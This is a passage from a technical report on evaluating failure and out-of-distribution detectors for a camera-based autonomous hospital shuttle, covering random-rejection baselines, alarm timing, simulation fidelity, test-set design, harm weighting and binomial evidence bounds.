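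Dario and colleagues used the count version to compare three monitors for their runway network. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified limits. The OOD monitor checked the four image properties described earlier, such as brightness and entropy. The third, a model-scope monitor, compared the network's internal features for each box with those of correct boxes from training. The nominal test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen.

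The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the published figures. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images and right on 79.8%. For example, the OOD monitor rejected 0.041/0.202 of the images the network got wrong and 0.150/0.798 of those it got right.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
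| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But the system also rejects 39% of the images on which the network was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

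The OOD monitor's figures are more worrying than its safety gain suggests. It rejected about 20% of the images the network got wrong and 19% of those the network got right, so its alarms gave almost no information about whether the network had made an error.

### Random rejection as a baseline

Any system can reduce its residual hazard by rejecting more outputs, even if it chooses them by drawing lots. Suppose a share h of all outputs is wrong and the detector rejects a share a. Random rejection at the same alarm rate would then give

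safety gain = a × h

residual hazard = (1 − a) × h

availability cost = a × (1 − h).

For the OOD monitor, a is 0.041 + 0.150 = 0.191, so random rejection would have a safety gain of 0.191 × 0.202, or 0.039. The monitor's gain was 0.041, a difference of about five wrong images out of 447 in the test set, which could easily be chance.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Safety gain | Gain from random rejection | Selective risk |
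|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

The model-scope monitor is the only one that clearly beats random rejection on its own, catching about 41 more wrong images. All three monitors together caught about 32 more than random rejection at their higher alarm rate, so most of the improvement from adding the other two came from rejecting more images.

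Selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, supports the same conclusion. Random rejection doesn't change it on average, because the accepted images contain the same proportion of errors as before. The three monitors almost halved the residual hazard but reduced selective risk only from 20% to about 18%.

Dario and colleagues see evidence that the monitors are complementary, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The baseline weakens this argument too, since even three random monitors would look complementary by this standard. If the three monitors rejected the same shares of wrong images but did so independently, their combined gain would be 0.102, slightly more than the 0.097 observed.

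The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor. An aircraft outside its specified approach should not rely on the network even if the network is right, so some of the monitor's rejections are necessary whatever the error rate.

Guerin and colleagues report a monitor that matched random rejection even more closely. In a test on small photographs with altered brightness, it rejected 22.8% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. Rejecting the same share of images at random would also have given a safety gain of 0.074.

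Residual hazard can look even better on corrupted images. When Dario and colleagues added a medium amount of defocus blur to the runway images, the network was wrong on 42.1% of them. The OOD monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image (its safety gain of 0.421 and availability cost of 0.579 add up to 1). It left no residual hazard in six of the 15 corruption tests, and in each of those it rejected at least 99.8% of the images. In six other tests, it rejected a larger share of the images the network got right than of those it got wrong.

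Rejecting every blurred image can still be a sensible policy. If half the images were blurred and half normal, the OOD monitor would reject 74% of the images the model gets wrong and 53% of those it gets right, because blur causes errors and the monitor detects blur. The result therefore depends on how often blur occurs in service. An engineer should calculate the random baseline both within each condition and for the expected mix of conditions.

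The model-scope monitor had a different weakness. Under severe noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The monitor rejected only 6% of those images, but 46% of the ones the network got right. This is probably because the monitor examines features only for the boxes the network draws, and there may be no box if noise prevents the network from finding the runway. The same design would be a poor choice for the shuttle, where the most dangerous errors are missing boxes.

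The shuttle's engineers should report safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost together, because a detector can eliminate residual hazard by rejecting every image or availability cost by rejecting none. They should also report the same metrics for random rejection at the same alarm rate. On the shuttle's first test set, the detector rejected 6.4% of the images and had a safety gain of 4.5%, about 14 times the 0.32% that random rejection at that rate would have had.

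### Scoring whole episodes and the time of the alarm

The runway study treats each image as independent, but a vehicle needs one alarm at the right time. Researchers working on robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations have developed ways to score whole runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested failure detectors on three simulated tasks and two real ones, such as folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target. They made some runs harder by changing the size, shape or starting position of the objects. Their detector raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are highly uncertain.

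A failure counts as caught if the alarm sounds at any time during the failed run. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Detection time is the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum run length, averaged over the caught failures. Either metric can mislead if reported alone. A detector that alarms only at the last moment can have high balanced accuracy but be too late to prevent failures. One that alarms at the start of every run has a perfect detection time but gives a false alarm in every successful run.

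Römer and colleagues therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ × [mean credit over all failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm].

A caught failure earns one minus its detection time, and a missed failure earns nothing. A detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run therefore scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. One of the older detectors got this score on the chair task, with a detection time of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

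On the rope task, the new metric, timestep-wise accuracy, reversed the order of the two best detectors. The combined detector had a slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.85 compared with 0.82 for a detector that used only the uncertainty of the planned actions. But the uncertainty-only detector had a shorter detection time, at 0.13 compared with 0.33, and a higher timestep-wise accuracy, at 0.75 compared with 0.68.

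Averaged over the five tasks, the combined detector caught about nine in ten failures but raised a false alarm in 35% of the successful runs. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose every detector's settings by timestep-wise accuracy on the same five tasks. The study is good evidence that accuracy and speed need to be scored together, but it gives no reason to expect a false-alarm rate near the shuttle's limit.

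Timestep-wise accuracy doesn't quite fit the shuttle either, because it rewards every small gain in speed. For the fallen load, an alarm after 4 seconds is as good as one after 1 second, while an alarm after 5 seconds is too late. A better measure is the margin:

margin = last useful moment for an alarm − moment of the alarm.

The detection rate is the share of dangerous episodes with a margin of zero or more. Dangerous episodes without an alarm count as missed detections. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages detection time only over correctly flagged failures, and warns that a detector that raises very few alarms can have a low detection time without being useful.

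| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an alarm, in either scenario | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delay from first view to alarm | 0.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Fallen load (4.4 seconds available), caught in time | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Patient on trolley (1.0 second available), caught in time | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

C's average delay is a quarter of D's, but D is better for fallen loads and useless for trolleys. The engineers should therefore report the margins separately for each row of the must-catch list, along with the number of episodes without an alarm.

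Someone also has to decide when each failure begins. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through robot runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when it recovered, if it did. For most of its failures, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) averaged the onset times that three people marked. Timing is easier to decide for the shuttle, because the engineers can calculate the last useful moment from distance, speed and braking.

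A detector that recognises failures only as they happen may still be useful for a robot that has dropped a cup, but on the shuttle, an alarm at the moment of impact would count as a miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

False alarms should also be counted per episode. The surgical study recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of these as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run from the same source should exceed that threshold at most one time in 20. If the shuttle's engineers set a threshold this way from 19 laps, at four laps an hour they could expect up to one false alarm every five hours, which is twenty times the shuttle's limit.

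How a detector combines scores over time also affects the result. Römer and colleagues found that alarms based on a single moment flagged most successful runs, while adding the scores over a short sliding window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding all scores since the start of a run improved accuracy in some cases, but mainly because failed runs lasted longer and accumulated higher totals. If the shuttle's dangerous test episodes were longer than its ordinary ones, the engineers could likewise mistake the effect of length for better detection.

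For episodes, the equivalent of random rejection is an alarm that sounds at random times, with the same average frequency as the detector. At 36 alarms an hour, it would catch a fallen load in time in about 4% of episodes and a trolley in about 1%. A detector that stops the shuttle 36 times an hour can easily beat these rates and still be unusable, so the engineers also have to compare it with the required detection rate and false-alarm limit.

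### How far to trust a simulated score

The most relevant scores count accidents, which engineers can simulate but can't cause in reality. The results then depend on how the simulated vehicle and its surroundings behave. In the pedestrian test by Guerin and colleagues, the car stopped instantly. With realistic braking, some alarms that prevented an accident would have come too late, so the monitor might have prevented fewer than half of the accidents. The test may also have overstated how much the monitor reduced availability, because each run ended when the car braked, whereas a real car could drive on once the road was clear.

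The same assumption would distort the shuttle's results. The trolley comes into view at 16 metres, a distance the shuttle covers in 2.9 seconds. If the simulated shuttle could stop instantly, an alarm after 2 seconds would prevent the collision. A real shuttle takes time to stop, so the alarm must come within 1.0 second. If a wet road reduced braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the alarm would have to come within about half a second.

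The engineers can test the effect of such assumptions by changing them one at a time and repeating the same episodes. They should start with braking, processing delay and the pedestrian's behaviour, and report the range of results. If a plausible change lowers the detection rate below 0.97, the simulation doesn't support the claim until someone has measured the true value.

The detector may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, and changing the braking model won't test for this. Dario and colleagues trained and tested their network only on the synthetic images in their dataset, not the real footage, so their figures don't measure how the monitors would perform on a real approach. For the shuttle, the engineers could recreate part of the campus loop in the simulator and compare the detector's scores with those from real laps in similar light. If the detector raises far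 more alarms during ordinary driving in simulation than on the real loop, or the reverse, its simulated detection rate is probably unreliable too.

A more direct check is to stage some of the simulated episodes on a closed track, with a dummy on the trolley and the same speed, distance and lighting. The engineers then compare the alarm times episode by episode. If the detector raises the alarm in time for 18 of 20 simulated trolleys but only 11 of the 20 matching ones on the track, the simulation is too easy, and the engineers shouldn't use the simulated detection rate in the safety case. Equal totals wouldn't be enough to validate the simulation, because the detector could miss different episodes in each setting, which would suggest that it responds to different features of the images.

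Recorded video from the track avoids the problem of artificial images, but the recording continues unchanged after an alarm. It therefore shows when the alarm would have come and not what the fallback would have done. The engineers need braking tests or a simulation to learn that, and they need to check separately whether the staged scenes represent those on the campus road.

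## Building tests from unfamiliar scenarios

The shuttle's detector is meant to catch situations that its developers did not foresee, so a test of it has to include such situations. But anyone who writes one into a test plan has already foreseen it. The engineers can reduce this problem by taking test cases from several sources, withholding them from the detector's designers, and estimating how often scenarios missing from the test will occur.

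Car makers face the same problem. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing is faulty but the design can't cope with a situation. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. It aims to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard gives no method for determining the size of the hazardous set.

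### Where test cases come from

| Source | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Other image datasets | Rejecting weak detectors early | The images may differ from the training data in irrelevant ways, or contain familiar objects |
| Classes held out of training | Showing that a detector notices new objects in otherwise similar images | Developers must train a separate model without those classes, so the result isn't about the model in service |
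| Artificial corruption | Measuring sensitivity to one change at a chosen strength | Real glare or dirt may look different, and several changes may occur together |
| Simulation | Testing the timing of alarms and the fallback | The detector may respond differently to artificial images |
| Staged trials | Measuring the detection rate for listed scenarios with the real camera | The staff choose the props, and all the scenes share one test track |
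| Incident records | Showing that a scenario occurs and can injure people | Records omit unreported events and seldom include camera images |
| Field recordings | Measuring false alarms and how often scenarios occur | Dangerous errors are rare |

Other datasets are the easiest source of test images, but someone has to check that the images are unfamiliar. *In or Out?* (2023) found that common OOD test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contained objects from those classes. Good detectors often recognised these objects as familiar, which was scored as a mistake. The researchers then assembled a cleaner set, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images individually.

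Collecting only images that one model gets wrong creates a different bias. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) found that a test set designed to fool one network gave misleading results about how well other networks detect new classes. If the shuttle's engineers compared candidate detectors only on scenes that the current detector had missed, any replacement would probably look like an improvement.

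Incident records are a good source of scenarios the detector must catch, but a poor guide to how many such scenarios the records miss. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reviewed methods that extract scenarios from accident databases and found no explicit discussion of how well the extracted scenarios covered the critical ones.

For field recordings, Cheng and colleagues suggest using everything that a fleet with the same configuration records over a long period, such as a year, including natural data from outside the operating domain. This is practical if the cameras first go on vehicles that people drive. The hospital could fit the shuttle's camera to a staffed minibus and run the detector without connecting it to the brakes. The minibus also runs at night and in snow, which are outside the shuttle's operating domain, so its recordings would show whether the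 detector raises an alarm in those conditions.

The engineers can then check which combinations of conditions the recordings lack. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes each stretch of driving by features that are either present or absent, such as oncoming traffic. Three independent features give 2³ = 8 scenario classes, so drives that show only one class cover 12.5% of them. Ten features would give the shuttle 1,024 classes, too many to stage. Covering each pair of features in all four present-or-absent combinations requires only 180 combinations, and each episode covers 45 of them.

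*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a similar coverage measure to help choose new test data. The measure can suggest unlikely combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which someone has to filter out. High coverage can also leave important gaps, as *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out. If none of the ten features describes reflective objects, the engineers could cover every combination without testing the sheet of mirror glass.

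### Natural shift in liver scans

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a network already in use for outlining the liver in CT scans. They used routine scans of 400 patients from one hospital's own database and 100 from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. They set the thresholds on a separate group of 400 patients.

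Three readers rated each outline, and it counted as a failure if a majority judged that it needed major editing. The internal group had 13 failures and the external group had five. The first three detectors in the table use the network's confidence or its raw outputs. The others compare five versions of the network, each trained on a different part of the data.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 18 | False alarms, internal | False alarms, external |
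|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 9 | 20% | 48% |
| Energy score | 4 | 15% | 40% |
| Temperature scaling | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 15 | 37% | 46% |
| Agreement between outlined volumes | 16 | 23% | 24% |
| Agreement between outlined surfaces, within 2 mm | 18 | 12% | 23% |

Many of the failures involved enlarged liver lobes, cysts or tumours. A test made of blurred scans or scans of other organs would have missed these causes.

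The external scans came from many more scanner models, but the readers rated the outlines almost the same in both groups. Most of the detectors still raised far more false alarms on the external scans. An evaluator who labelled every external scan as OOD would have counted those alarms as successes.

The study is good evidence that confidence-based detectors can miss natural failures. With only 18 failures, it is weaker evidence for the winning method, which the researchers developed themselves. The number of failures also depended on who judged them. One radiologist classed 10% of the internal outlines as failures, compared with 3% by majority vote. The shuttle's labelling rule should be checked for the same effect.

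### Keeping places, days and objects out of training

Leakage occurs when training gives a model information about the test that it would not have in service. Leakage usually makes the results look too good. Driving data is prone to this because the same vehicles pass the same places repeatedly.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in a popular driving benchmark were within 4 metres of a training scene. They retrained several driving models on data divided by place, then compared them with models trained on the original division, testing both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The models that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not seen the places before. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

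The model with the largest loss had a gap of 6.9 points in places that an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized places. The effect can be larger for networks that draw road maps. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the best camera-based method's accuracy score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 when the training and test places no longer overlapped.

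An earlier study trained one driving model without data from Pittsburgh and found no drop in performance on a test with partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues trained two other models without Pittsburgh data and tested them on the original recordings. Both lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes. They did not test whether this drop would persist with re-rendered scenes.

None of these experiments tested an OOD detector, but leakage could inflate a detector's results in the same way. The detector would probably give a place from its training data a low unfamiliarity score and raise fewer false alarms there than in a new place.

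The shuttle is an unusual case because it will always drive the same loop. Anything the detector learns about that loop will still apply in service, so the test can use the same campus, but it needs different days and objects. If the engineers put alternate images from one lap into the training and test sets, nearly every test image will have an almost identical neighbour in training. They should reserve whole days for testing, spread over the seasons, and use different rolls of carpet for tuning and testing.

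*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check that compares compact fingerprints of the images to find near-copies across the two sets. The check is useful, but it may not match photos of the same carpet taken from different angles.

The location of a staged test can also give away which episodes contain the hazard. If every fallen load appears on a closed track and all ordinary driving takes place on the campus loop, a detector that responds only to the unfamiliar track will seem to catch every load. The engineers can check for this by running the same episodes on the track without the load, where the detector should raise no alarm.

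### Choosing cases that could prove the detector wrong

Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and for verification data that the developers can't use while building the model. The same separation makes sense for the detector. Its designers know which image properties it measures and may choose props that change those properties, even without meaning to. Hospital porters and gardeners know what turns up on the road and would probably suggest different objects.

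The test should include both subtle and obvious novelty. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found subtle examples among ImageNet's own labelling errors, such as a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. These images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best pairing of a conventional classifier and a detector missed 64% of the unfamiliar ones. For leading methods of this kind, the miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark.

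The shuttle's detector wouldn't necessarily miss 64% of hazards, because confusing two fish is harmless and the study started with images that people had already mislabelled. For the shuttle, a carpet the colour of the road is a subtle case, and a bright red sofa is an obvious one. A detector that catches only the sofa adds little protection if the model would have drawn a box around the sofa anyway.

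The same study shows why labels need independent checks. Two annotators examined 2,597 images that earlier reviewers had been unable to assign to a class, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Only 655 images showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, and 980 remained ambiguous. The other 962 contained a familiar object, so treating all the images as unfamiliar would have mislabeled more than a third of them.

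The test should also include familiar but difficult inputs, such as heavy rain, low sun, and crowds at the end of a hospital shift. If the model handles them correctly, they show whether the detector treats difficult scenes as dangerous and stops the shuttle needlessly. If the model fails, as with the man in the grey coat, the engineers should record the error under familiar scenes. Otherwise, a detector that is good at finding errors in familiar scenes could appear to be good at finding them in unfamiliar ones.

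Sahu and Carlan define an adequate test set as one that uncovers defects from every identified safety-critical class. They therefore expect performance to fall when engineers add good test cases. Such a set helps find weaknesses, but its error rate doesn't estimate the error rate in service, because it contains a higher proportion of hard cases. The shuttle needs both this kind of test and a sample of ordinary operation. Sahu and Carlan suggest runtime monitors as protection against inputs that the tests leave out, but a monitor can't protect against omissions from its own tests.

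The engineers must not use the final test until they have finalized the detector, its threshold and the labelling rule. If they study the missed episodes and then change the detector, that test becomes development data and they need new scenes. They also need new scenes if they update the monitored model. Bennett and colleagues warn that an old threshold may work less well after an update, so someone has to find new failures and use them to reset it.

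### When a pooled detection rate hides a weakness

Suppose the final test contains 1,000 dangerous model errors. The engineers produced 970 of them by blurring images, which takes little effort, and the other 30 by staging fallen loads.

| Scenario class | Dangerous errors | Caught in time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur | 970 | 970 | 100% |
| Fallen load | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 982 | 98.2% |

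The overall detection rate is above the required 97%, yet the detector misses most of the fallen loads. The rate is high mainly because the test set contains many blurred images, which are easy to make.

The runway study showed that a monitor can behave very differently under different artificial corruptions, so even "blur" or "noise" may be too broad a class. The shuttle's engineers should report the number of errors, timely alarms and misses for every row of the must-catch list. Within a row, they should separate conditions that could change the result, such as dry and wet roads.

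### Weighting each scenario by expected harm

The safety case still needs an overall rate to compare with the 97%. To get one, the engineers can weight each class by the harm it would cause without a detector. For class i, using the same quantities as in the harm equation, the weight is

w_i = λ_i · p_i · e_i / Σ(λ · p · e),

and the harm-weighted detection rate is the sum of w_i × d_i over all classes. The number of test cases in a class no longer affects its influence on the result, only how precisely the engineers know d_i.

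The table adds the patient on the trolley and gives each class its own chance of harm, e. The model's chance of a dangerous error is 0.1 in every class, and the total harm is still 100 per 10 million hours. All the values are invented.

| Scenario class | Scenarios per hour | Chance that an error causes harm | Harms per 10 million hours without a detector | Weight | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
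| Fallen load | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.4 | 12/30 = 40% |
| Patient on trolley | 0.00025 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.5 | 19/20 = 95% |
| Blurred view | 0.00025 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.1 | 970/970 = 100% |

The harm-weighted rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 95% + 0.1 × 100% = 73.5%. Pooling the same results gives 1,001/1,020, or 98.1%. With the pooled rate, the harm equation predicts about 4 harms in 10 million hours, which is within the limit of 5. With the weighted rate, it predicts about 28.

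The weights also need evidence, because they are claims about the world. The people responsible for the safety of the whole shuttle should justify them, using the same sources as for the harm equation. An independent assessor should review the weights before anyone sees the detector's results. The detector's supplier shouldn't choose them, because a small weight for fallen loads would hide the detector's weakest result.

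It also helps to check how much the conclusion depends on the weights. The detector catches 40% of fallen loads, so even if it caught everything else, it could reach 97% overall only if fallen loads accounted for at most 5% of the harm. The engineers put that share at 40%, so they can reject the detector without settling the exact weights.

### Estimating how many scenario types are still missing

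The weights cover only listed scenarios. To estimate what is missing, the engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for problems such as the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species. After n observations, the estimated chance that the next one is of a new type is

U = f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

Suppose the minibus records 500 hours of driving, and a reviewer finds 50 encounters with unfamiliar objects on the road. Five types, including cleaning machines and delivery robots, account for 46 of them. A tarpaulin, a mattress, a swan and a person in a costume appear once each. The estimate is therefore 4/50, or 8%.

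The reasoning is to leave out each encounter in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 49. It does not for four of the 50, so the rest of the sample would not have prepared the engineers for 8% of the encounters. The inverse of the estimate, which *STADS* (2018) uses in software testing, gives the expected wait for a new type, here 12 or 13 encounters.

Four types in 500 hours is about one new type every 125 hours. Most will be harmless, but if one in eight were as dangerous as the scenarios on the must-catch list, those types would add 0.001 scenarios per hour and double λ. If the detector caught none of the resulting errors, they would cause 100 harms in 10 million hours, twenty times the limit.

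To keep this contribution to 1 harm in 10 million hours under the same worst-case assumption, dangerous new types would have to appear no more than once in 100,000 hours. One minibus driving ten hours a day would need 27 years to record that many hours. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the same difficulty for cars, where finding enough hazards before deployment may cost too much if a great many types are rare. The Good-Turing estimate can therefore show that the shuttle's list is badly incomplete, but probably not that it is complete enough.

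The worst-case assumption is harsh, since the detector is meant to catch new scenarios. A milder estimate could use the detector's detection rate on types of scenario that the engineers kept out of all tuning. They would then have to argue that new scenarios will resemble those types.

The estimate itself can mislead in several ways:

- **Changing conditions.** It assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same mix as in service. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, show how to correct for a known difference. If lunchtime makes up half of the recordings but only a quarter of the shuttle's service, each new type seen at lunchtime counts for half. No such correction exists for a children's ward that opens next year.
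- **Repeated checking.** Engineers who look at the estimate every week and stop when it is low may stop at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore developed an upper bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. They tested it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new failure type in the next session was below 10%.
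- **The definition of a type.** If the reviewer counts the tarpaulin and the mattress together as "fallen load", only two types appear once and the estimate halves to 4%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied related estimates to recordings of human movement. With very finely divided types, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. A type should be narrow enough that the detector performs about equally well on everything in it.
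- **Relying on alarms.** If the reviewer looks only at moments when the detector raised an alarm, types that it can't detect will never enter the count. Someone has to review the other footage too, or a random sample of it.

### Why a general claim is out of reach

Better sampling can't show that a detector will recognise every unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much of that data it has. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

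Overlap is one obstacle, because an image that could come from either source has no certain label. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. An image absent from the training set may be of a familiar kind that the developers did not happen to collect, or it may be of an unfamiliar kind. The training data fit both explanations, so either answer the detector gives could be wrong.

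Restrictions on the inputs can make the problem solvable. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough training images it will rarely reject a familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the two sources don't overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly. In both cases, we can say in advance how much training data is enough only if we also limit how widely the familiar inputs can spread.

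The shuttle's engineers can't assume such a distance, and the most dangerous objects may be the ones that lack it. An image of a grey carpet on a grey road may differ less from an ordinary road image than two ordinary road images taken in different light differ from each other.

These theorems cover the worst case, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular campus. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data are less difficult than the worst case. The theorems are also about recognising unfamiliar inputs, whereas the shuttle's requirement is about dangerous errors, which the engineers can measure for each listed scenario.

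The claim in the safety case should therefore name the scenario types, the route and the conditions that the tests covered. For dangerous objects outside those types, the shuttle needs protection that doesn't depend on the detector flagging them as unfamiliar in camera images, such as a lower speed limit or a bumper that stops the vehicle on light contact.

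## How much evidence supports a claimed detection rate

Even a claim limited to listed scenarios, one route and stated conditions needs enough test cases to support it. The shuttle's detector caught 45 of 50 dangerous errors in its first test, but at the usual 95% confidence level this result supports a detection rate of only about 80%. The required rate is 32/33 (about 97%), which allows one miss in 33 dangerous errors.

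### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the detector misses each dangerous error with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n errors in a test is (1 − m)^n. At the limit of m = 1/33, this chance falls to 5% or less when

(32/33)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(32/33) ≈ 97.4.

The engineers therefore need 98 dangerous errors without a miss. If the detector misses k errors, the upper bound on its miss rate is the value of m for which the chance of k or fewer misses is 5%:

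Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · m^i · (1 − m)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of n. Statisticians call this the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound. With one miss, the test needs 155 errors to bring the bound down to 1/33.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, which a detector that falls short of the requirement would pass at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular detector is adequate.

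A small test can also reject a good detector. The last column of the table shows how often a detector with a true detection rate of 0.99 would pass.

| Misses allowed | Dangerous errors needed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.99 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 37% |
| 1 | 155 | 54% |
| 2 | 206 | 66% |
| 3 | 254 | 75% |

The engineers have to choose a row before the test starts. If they planned for 98 errors, saw one miss and then extended the test to 155, a detector exactly at the limit would have two chances to pass and would do so about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

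The 95% confidence level also applies only to the detection rate. The harm equation has seven uncertain inputs, and dividing a total doubt of 5% equally among them would raise the number of errors required in the first row from 98 to 161.

### Why only the model's errors count

The detection rate is calculated only over dangerous model errors, so episodes in which the model was right don't add to n. The shuttle's model makes a dangerous error in about one in ten must-catch scenarios, so the engineers would have to stage about 980 scenarios to get 98 errors, or about 1,550 to get 155.

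Suppose testers staged only 98 scenarios and the detector raised a timely alarm in every one. The model would have erred in about ten of them, and catching all ten errors is only enough evidence to claim a detection rate of at least 74%. The other 88 alarms came when the model's output was safe to use, so they show only that the detector reacts to unfamiliar scenes.

Collecting 98 errors in ordinary service would take about 980,000 hours. Staging scenes known to cause errors is faster, but the mix of errors may differ from the mix on the road.

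### Frames, days and props that repeat

The sample size is better counted as 98 episodes than as the nearly 4,000 images they produce at 40 per episode, because the images in an episode show the same person, prop and light. If the detector misses a hazard in one image, it will probably miss it in the next.

A common approximation for the number of independent cases in clustered data is

effective number = n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ],

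where b is the number of images in each episode and ρ is the correlation between results from the same episode. With ρ = 0.9, the 40 images are worth about 1.1 independent images. Thousands of images from that episode would still be worth no more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1.

Whole episodes can be clustered too. Suppose the engineers collect 98 errors over 14 days, seven a day, and errors from the same day have a correlation of 0.3 because they share weather and props. The effective number of errors is 98/2.8 = 35, and detecting all 35 would support a detection rate of about 92%. To support 97%, the engineers would need roughly 274 errors collected this way, or they could collect fewer errors per day over more days.

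Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision of a vehicle's safety monitor as one observation, rather than each camera sample. Because even successive decisions may depend on one another, they calculated how doubt about independence affects the confidence an assessor can justify. With any such doubt, confidence first rose as decisions without a failure accumulated but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this dependence with a separate probability that the software fails again immediately after a failure.

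The simplest remedy for the shuttle is to vary the day, place, prop and staff between episodes. If the engineers can't avoid repetition, they should calculate the bound from the effective number and explain how they estimated ρ.

### A separate rate for ten scenario classes

To meet the harm limit, only the harm-weighted detection rate has to reach 97%. If the engineers divide the 98 errors among the scenario classes in proportion to expected harm, and the detector misses none, the bound applies to that weighted rate. The evidence for any one class is much weaker. With ten equally weighted classes, each has about ten errors, which again support a detection rate of only 74%.

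An assessor may want a 97% detection rate in each class, for example because the weights are uncertain. Each class then needs 98 errors with none missed, for a total of 980 errors and about 9,800 staged scenarios.

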